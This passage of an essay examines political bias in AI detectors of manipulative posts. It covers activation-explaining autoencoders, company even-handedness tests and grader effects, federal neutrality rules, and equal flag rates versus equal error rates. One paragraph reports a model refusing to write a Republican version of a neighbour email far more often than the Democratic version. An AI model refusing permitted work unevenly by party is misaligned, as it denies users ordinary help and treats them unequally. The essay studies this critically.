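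*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool that could help explain any gap. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. These descriptions can reveal traits that the model has inferred about a user, such as occupation. If the description of the immigrant post's activation mentioned a Republican author before the model had given its verdict, that would be a reason to test whether party affects the judgement. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions. The describing model could also be slanted itself, writing "fearmongering" for one post and "concern" for the other.

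A model that writes even-handedly about both political sides may still judge them unevenly. The consistency paper cites a finding by Huff and Lucas that models are more likely to call an invented attack terrorism if the attacker is Muslim or right-wing than if he is Christian or left-wing. The training could be adapted for detectors by rewarding a model for giving both posts in a matched pair the same verdict. It would also need pairs in which only one post is manipulative, because otherwise the model could get the full reward by calling every post harmless.

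### What the companies' own tests measure

Anthropic's test gives a model paired requests from opposing sides and checks whether it handles them comparably. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The company attributes these scores partly to training that rewards answers showing chosen traits, and partly to the instructions that accompany every conversation on its website. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that by October Anthropic's figure for three newer models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, was 99 per cent.

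These scores depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety team gave Opus 4.7 a score of 90 per cent on Anthropic's public test set, 5 points below Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders on 250 prompts, in an appendix to an earlier version of the test. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex, or when one side's case was clearly better argued, while Claude rated these pairs as uneven.

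The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own, and two outside graders judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 82 to 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was less even-handed on one request that the site repeated, declining to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

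OpenAI's own test scores each answer separately for five kinds of bias. In October 2025 the company estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses had nothing to do with politics, however. If 5.75 per cent were political, as in Anthropic's sample of conversations, the estimate would mean fewer than about 1 in 575 political responses. That is still a low rate, but the test can't detect whether a model writes a better essay for one side than for the other, because it doesn't compare answers to paired requests.

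Neither company tests how a model judges whether someone else's post is manipulative, so a model could score 99 per cent on either test and still flag the immigrant post more readily than the billionaire post.

### Federal rules on neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Anthropic had publicised its work on even-handedness in November, as the administration stepped up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025).

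The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't regulate how a social network moderates posts. Its neutrality principle applies to outputs and intentions. A scare-tactic direction made uneven by lopsided training text would be neither an output nor intentional, so an agency could buy a detector built on it without anyone clearly breaking the rule. An agency that wanted a detector to be equally accurate across political sides would have to ask for its error rates on each side.

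### Equal flag rates or equal error rates

An agency or platform that asks for an even detector must decide what counts as even, because a detector usually can't equalise every measure when the sides' base rates differ. The detector could flag the same share of each side's posts, or make the same share of mistakes on each side.

The best argument for equal flag rates is that anyone can check them without deciding what is true. Error rates depend on labels, and the people who assign them may be biased. In the earlier example of annotators who disliked one side, a detector that copied their labels appeared to make no errors, and its unequal flag rates were the only hint of their bias. Equal flag rates might also help a platform keep the trust of users who don't read audits.

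But if one side does post more propaganda, equal flag rates require mistakes. In the first invented example, side A had 100 propaganda posts in 1,000 and received 125 flags, while side B had 200 in 1,000 and received 200 flags. Raising A's flags to 200 would mean flagging at least 100 harmless posts instead of 45. Cutting B's flags to 125 would mean missing at least 75 propaganda posts instead of 40. Either way, the platform would treat two equally manipulative posts differently because of what other people on each author's side had written. A side could also post more propaganda without receiving a larger share of the flags.

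Equal error rates, measured on posts that Republicans and Democrats label the same way, are a better target than equal flag rates. Supporters of equal flag rates can reply that nobody knows the true base rates, which is a good reason to distrust labels from a single political camp but not to give up on labels. Republicans and Democrats largely agree about which news sites are unreliable, and a platform can measure how much they agree about individual posts by having both label the same random sample. A large gap in flag rates is still a good reason to compare error rates this way.

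If the two groups still disagree about a post after discussing it, there is no agreed answer to check the detector against. A platform could leave such posts up and at most name the technique they use. It should also publish how many disputed posts come from each political side, because if most come from one side, the posts the groups agree on are weak evidence of how the detector treats that side.
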